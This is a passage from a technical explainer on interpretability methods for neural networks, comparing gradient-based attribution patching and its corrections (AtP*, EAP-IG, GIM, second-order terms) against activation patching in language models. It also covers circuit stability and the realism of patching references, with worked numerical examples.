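To tell these cases apart, researchers can first compare IG scores at two step counts to rule out integration errors. They can then alter only the pixels in the remaining speckles, first by a tiny amount and then by larger ones, and compare the change in output with the gradient's prediction. As a control, they should alter an equal number of randomly chosen pixels by the same amounts. If the prediction holds only for tiny alterations, the speckles reflect a local ripple. If the output keeps changing as the alterations grow, the network does respond to scattered pixels, at least when they are altered this way.

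Testing whether that response matters on ordinary images requires a change that leaves the image ordinary. Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures make this possible. Researchers could take a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, replace the baboon with a wok from the same dataset, and measure the change in the probability of "espresso". The network has trained on pairs of both kinds, so both pictures resemble its training data. If the probability changes over many such swaps, a map should mark the second object, and a cleaner map that leaves it blank is wrong. If the probability stays the same, marks on the second object do not describe how the network handles realistic pictures, even if the gradient there is accurate.

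## Language models, where the true effect can be measured

Tests on photographs are hard to interpret because there is no neutral way to remove a pixel. Language models allow a more direct test. Researchers can replace the value of one internal component with the one it takes on another prompt, rerun the model and measure how much the output changes. They can then compare a gradient-based estimate with the measured change to see how large the error is and where in the network it arises.

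### Swapping one activation

The language models in these studies are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks process each token separately with thousands of neurons. Each head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read.

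Activation patching compares two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the indirect-object task, in which the clean prompt mentions Mary and John and then has John give a bottle of milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which makes Mary and John about equally likely. The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Measuring the effect of one attention head takes four steps:

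1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's activation, the list of numbers it outputs.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the first metric from the second.

If $a$ is the clean activation, $a + \delta$ the saved one and $M$ the metric as a function of this activation, the effect is

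$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Each component needs its own run, and a large model has a great many components. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one gradient calculation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the metric at the clean activation:

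$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. The formula is gradient times input, except that the change between prompts replaces the input's value.

The estimate fails when the clean activation lies on a plateau. Suppose the metric is $1 - e^{-5a}$, the earlier saturation example, and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 0. The true change is −0.993, but the slope at 1 predicts −0.034. Adding the second-order term improves the estimate only to −0.118. Most of the change happens near 0, and the slope and curvature at 1 carry little information about that region.

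Researchers mostly use these scores to find circuits, which are small parts of the network that each account for one behavior. A circuit is usually a set of heads and MLP blocks and the connections between them, called edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has 32,491 edges. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when they overwrite every edge outside the circuit with that edge's value from the corrupted prompt. They looked for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

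### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

An attention head compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much the head reads from each token. If a patch changes a single key, the weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the patch lowers the token's score, relative to the others, from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but the slope at 8 predicts a drop of only 0.003.

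Kramár and colleagues correct this in a method called AtP\*. They recompute the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiply the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention components.

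AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through changes in what later layers do. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent gives a total of about 0.001, so the component seems irrelevant. The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate from that pass is 1.

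Kramár and colleagues checked this account on the three neurons that GradDrop improved most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its error would have to come from indirect effects that cancel one another. GradDrop helped less when averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

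These tests concern the ranking of components, not the size of their effects. Kramár and colleagues assume that users will patch the highest-ranked candidates anyway, which will reveal any component whose effect the gradient overestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous because nobody checks the components ranked low. The researchers therefore also patch random groups of low-ranked components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

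### Gradients between the two prompts

Hanna and colleagues apply the idea of integrated gradients to edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five evenly spaced points on the line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The last point is the clean prompt itself. The other four are blends of token embeddings that no text could produce, because no token has an embedding halfway between "John" and "Sally".

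On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits built from activation patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. Those circuits are also imperfect, since scoring each edge on its own can miss how edges work together.

EAP-IG improves circuits, but it does not estimate the effect of patching one component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that EAP-IG moves all the components at once, which mixes their interactions into each score. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, and both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either component alone removes the whole output, an effect of −1. Averaging gradients while both move together gives each a score of −1/2. Plain attribution patching gives the correct −1 for each, because the product is linear in each component when the other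 is fixed. The same scores looked wrong as gradient times input because they had to add up to the total change, but isolated patching effects do not have to.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that gradients were close to zero in the first and last fifths of the EAP-IG path. With five steps, three of the sampled points (at 0.2, 0.8 and 1) fall inside or at the edge of these flat stretches. EAP-GP therefore bends the path, at each step moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output for the corrupted activation. It improved faithfulness by up to 17.7 per cent in tests on six tasks in three sizes of GPT-2.

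The activations on this path may not resemble those of any text, since the method selects them only by their effect on the output. Many activations can produce the same output, so the update rule does not guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. But EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations, as if the path had covered it, so the scores may not add up to the change in output.

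### Changing the backward pass

Other repairs still use a single prompt but change how the gradient travels back through the network. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with the scores that layer-wise relevance propagation passes back, and it needs only one backward pass. On 100 indirect-object prompts and eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, its scores were closer to activation patching than the gradient's, mainly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

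*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, which targets a side effect of the softmax called attention self-repair. Suppose a head reads from three positions with comparison scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the first two positions carry the same information. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 shifts its weight to the other, so the head's output falls by only 0.3 per cent. Lowering both to 0 reduces the output by a third. The gradient for either score is therefore tiny, even though the two together have a large effect. During the backward pass, GIM adjusts how sharply the softmax concentrates its weights, holds the scaling in layer normalisation fixed and normalises the gradients.

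In this example, patching one score also has a tiny effect, so the plain gradient predicts the effect correctly. This may be why GIM helps find circuits but often predicts single patches poorly. Zhang and Wang found that it had larger errors than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. But in a smaller comparison with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, slightly better than AtP\* at 2.9 per cent.

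| Method | Where it takes gradients | Could a real prompt produce those activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Clean prompt | Yes |
| AtP\* | Clean prompt, averaging over backward passes that each skip a layer | Yes, but the recomputed attention weights combine two prompts |
| EAP-IG | Clean prompt and four blends of embeddings | Only the clean prompt |
| EAP-GP | Points on a path that follows the model's output | Only the starting point |
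| RelP and GIM | One prompt, with altered rules for the backward pass | Yes, but the result is not the model's own gradient |

### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang divide the true effect of a patch into three parts:

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first part is the attribution patching estimate. The second uses the Hessian $H$ of the metric with respect to the activation. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes between the two activations. Adding the second part to the estimate leaves only $\Phi$ as error.

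The full Hessian of a large activation would take too much memory, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. A program can get this product by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

When the two activations are far apart, one correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the distance into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each, which divides the limit on the remainder by $K^2$. The exponential example shows why this is necessary:

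| Estimate for $1 - e^{-5a}$ | Patch from 1 to 0 | Patch from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First order | −0.034 | 5 |
| Second order, one step | −0.118 | −7.5 |
| Second order, five steps | −0.867 | 0.786 |
| True effect | −0.993 | 0.993 |

From 0 to 1, the single correction doubles the error and reverses the sign of the estimate. Using five steps brings both estimates much closer to the true effect. But the intermediate steps use activations that might not occur for any prompt, such as a head's output halfway between its clean and corrupted values.

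Zhang and Wang measured error by averaging the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, then dividing by the range of the true effects. In the table's "later year" task, the model has to complete a date so that a war ends after it begins. For that task and the factual prompts, they corrupted the text by replacing one token with a random one.

| Error on the top five heads (%) | Attribution patching | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | IG on one head at a time, ten steps |
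|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The gradient is least reliable for the heads that researchers most want to find, such as these five, and more reliable for a typical head. In four smaller models, attribution patching had a median relative error of 4 to 7 per cent across all heads, and one correction reduced this to about 1 per cent.

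Pythia-410M behaves like the patch from 0 to 1. One correction more than doubled its error, and five steps reduced it to slightly below the uncorrected level. On factual prompts, even five steps left errors of 32 to 64 per cent across five models. Curvature may not explain all of this error. IG applied to a single head converges to the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, so its error should shrink towards zero. On Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35, so something other than too few steps must account for much of it.

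### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that nonlinearity at the patched component contributes little. They compared the curvature of the model's output, as a function of a neuron's input, with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. In three families of models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than with no correction. They argue that earlier repairs such as AtP\* and GIM fall short because they account only for local effects. AtP\* goes further than a local curvature correction by recomputing the softmax exactly, but it still approximates everything after the softmax as linear.

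The comparison for neurons has a gap. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $f(z)$ its activation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(f)\, f''(z) + M''(f)\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by the slope of the rest of the network. The second comes from the curvature of the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang's local measure is $f''(z)$, which leaves out the slope $M'(f)$. Because that slope differs from neuron to neuron, the measure can match the total poorly even when the first term makes up nearly all of the total.

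Their other measurements suggest that the first term is larger for neurons. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect, because the input determines the activation. But the typical error of attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 35.2 per cent before the function and 4.3 per cent after it, and in Pythia-2.8B it was 35.4 per cent before and 6.2 per cent after. Most of the error therefore arises in the neuron's own activation function. Kramár and colleagues patch after the function because this avoids that error without changing the true effect.

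The main cause of error therefore depends on the component. For queries and keys, it is often the saturated softmax that immediately follows. For a neuron's input, it is the neuron's activation function. An attention head's output doesn't pass through such a function at the point of the patch, so any error must come from later layers, as Zhang and Wang say.

Their fastest correction, designed for large models, computes $H\delta$ once for all heads together and takes each head's part, which wrongly includes its interactions with the other heads. For the product $x_1x_2$, the uncorrected estimate of −1 for each component is exact, but the shared correction adds 1/2 to each, giving −1/2, the score from the joint path. Correcting each component separately avoids this error but takes far more compute. When Zhang and Wang corrected each edge separately, the five-step version found more faithful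 circuits than EAP and EAP-IG by two measures in five of six settings.

### A head that the gradient missed

Since most estimates need no correction, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to find those that do:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta|}$$

This score is the size of the second-order part divided by the size of the first-order estimate. They recommend correcting components that score above about 0.3. In 3,600 measurements on Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40 per cent of the components, including 89 per cent of those with a relative error above one half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply a rate of about 16 per cent among all components, so a flagged component is roughly twice as likely as the average component to have such an error.

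The score uses derivatives at a single point, so it can mislead in the same way as the estimate it checks. For the exponential patched from 1 to 0, the score is only 2.5, but the error is 28 times the estimate. The error can also be large when the score is low. The S-shaped function $\tanh(a)$ has no curvature at 0, so a patch from 0 to 3 scores 0, but the first-order estimate is 3 and the true change is 0.995.

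In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) detects repeated tokens, such as a name that occurs twice. On 50 indirect-object prompts, activation patching measured its effect as 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but the gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest estimates would have left it out of the circuit.

L4H11 had a reliability score of 1.32, well above the threshold. One second-order step raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The new estimate is still little more than half the true effect, and a circuit of the ten top-ranked heads would omit L4H11.

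The correction hardly changed the overall ranking of the 144 heads. The ranking's correlation with the true ranking was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. The correction helped near the cut-off, where a small change in rank decides whether a head belongs to the circuit. The top 20 included 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects before the correction, and all 20 after.

### Measuring a few effects exactly

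A newer method corrects estimates without a theory of what causes the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that errors follow patterns. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. On a single prompt, many errors had the same sign, and components whose effects were poorly estimated from the gradient on one prompt tended to be poorly estimated on others.

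Guided-AP patches a small sample of components and computes the median error of their gradient estimates. It adds this median to the estimate of every component it has not measured, then uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent, although the method measured only 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer.

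The sample has to include components with estimates of every size. When the researchers applied the median error from the components with the largest estimates to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

Because the errors share a sign, averaging over more prompts does not remove them. For factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. For the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, such corrections raised the error by 52 per cent, probably because the earlier measurements had concentrated on heads with large estimates. A correction that works for one task therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

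### Do two searches find the same circuit?

A circuit can be unstable even when the scores for its individual components are accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. The choice of prompts, corruption method, scoring method and cut-off can each change which components end up in the circuit. The paper notes that few studies report how uncertain their circuits are.

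Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistent circuits are on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components they had kept in at least half the examples. They did this once with whole heads and MLP blocks and once with single neurons.

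| Measure | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, heads and blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| The same share, single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's, heads and blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks look consistent largely because the same components appear for every task. Removing a different task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the circuit for the task being tested. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from one example to the next.

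The scoring method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, which made up more than 90 per cent of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Patching a sample of the components on which the two methods disagree would show which method is closer to the measured effects.

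Some inconsistency may come from the model itself. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems with one to eight digits in each number and scored the model's edges separately for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. The scores fell into about five families, depending on whether the first number was longer, the second was longer or the two were similar in length. The model's accuracy also differed between these cases, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points. If the model adds numbers in several ways, a single circuit for "addition" would average over different computations, and even error-free edge scores would vary between examples.

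Results can also vary with the choice of corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite evidence that different corruptions of the same task can lead to different circuits, and that a circuit found with one sentence template may not carry over to paraphrases. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights for many paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions these gradients share, and ranks heads and MLP weight matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it did about as well as the EAP methods or better. But the test overwrites the selected components with corrupted activations, so the choice of corruption still affects the evaluation.

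### Is the reference itself realistic?

The comparisons so far treat the effect measured by activation patching as the true effect, but patching may also create situations that never occur. A patch gives one head its value from the corrupted prompt while the other heads keep their clean values, and perhaps no text produces that combination. The later layers would then process an unnatural input, like a digit spliced together from two others.

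Kramár and colleagues avoid the crudest version of this problem by patching in only activations that the model produces on a real prompt, rather than zeros or averages. Hanna and colleagues note that zeros can fall outside a component's normal range and break the model even when the component is unimportant. But a value from a real prompt can still be one that never occurs alongside the model's other activations. If two heads always agree, like the two thermometers, and the metric is $11h_1 - 10h_2$, patching them one at a time from 1 to 0 changes the metric by −11 and 10. Attribution patching predicts both numbers exactly, but ordinary text never makes the heads disagree. A perfect match with patching therefore doesn't show that a score is relevant to how the model handles ordinary text.

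More realistic replacement values do not reliably make the gradient more accurate. Zhang and Wang compared zeros with activations from other prompts. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the median error of attribution patching was 13.2 per cent with zeros and 4.9 per cent with activations from other prompts. In Pythia-410M the order was reversed, with 9.4 per cent for zeros and 13.3 per cent for activations from other prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, on factual prompts, the two were close, at 19.2 and 17.0 per cent respectively.

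The reference also depends on the direction of the patch. For the product $x_1x_2$, changing one component from its clean to its corrupted value removes the whole output. Starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring one component changes nothing, because the other is still 0. The first experiment shows that each component is necessary, and the second that neither is sufficient. If either component is instead enough on its own, patching one from clean to corrupted has no effect, and restoring one recovers the whole output. Similarly, later layers can adjust to make up for a patched component, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their reference then understates the component's contribution.

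These problems limit what a patching result means, but patching is still a suitable standard for attribution patching, which is designed to estimate the effect of that intervention. For claims about normal behavior, researchers can take components that usually vary together and patch them all at once. In the example of the two agreeing heads, patching both changes the metric by −1, which matches the difference between the two real prompts. Finding such groups requires data on which activations occur together, and a group patch cannot show how much each component contributes.
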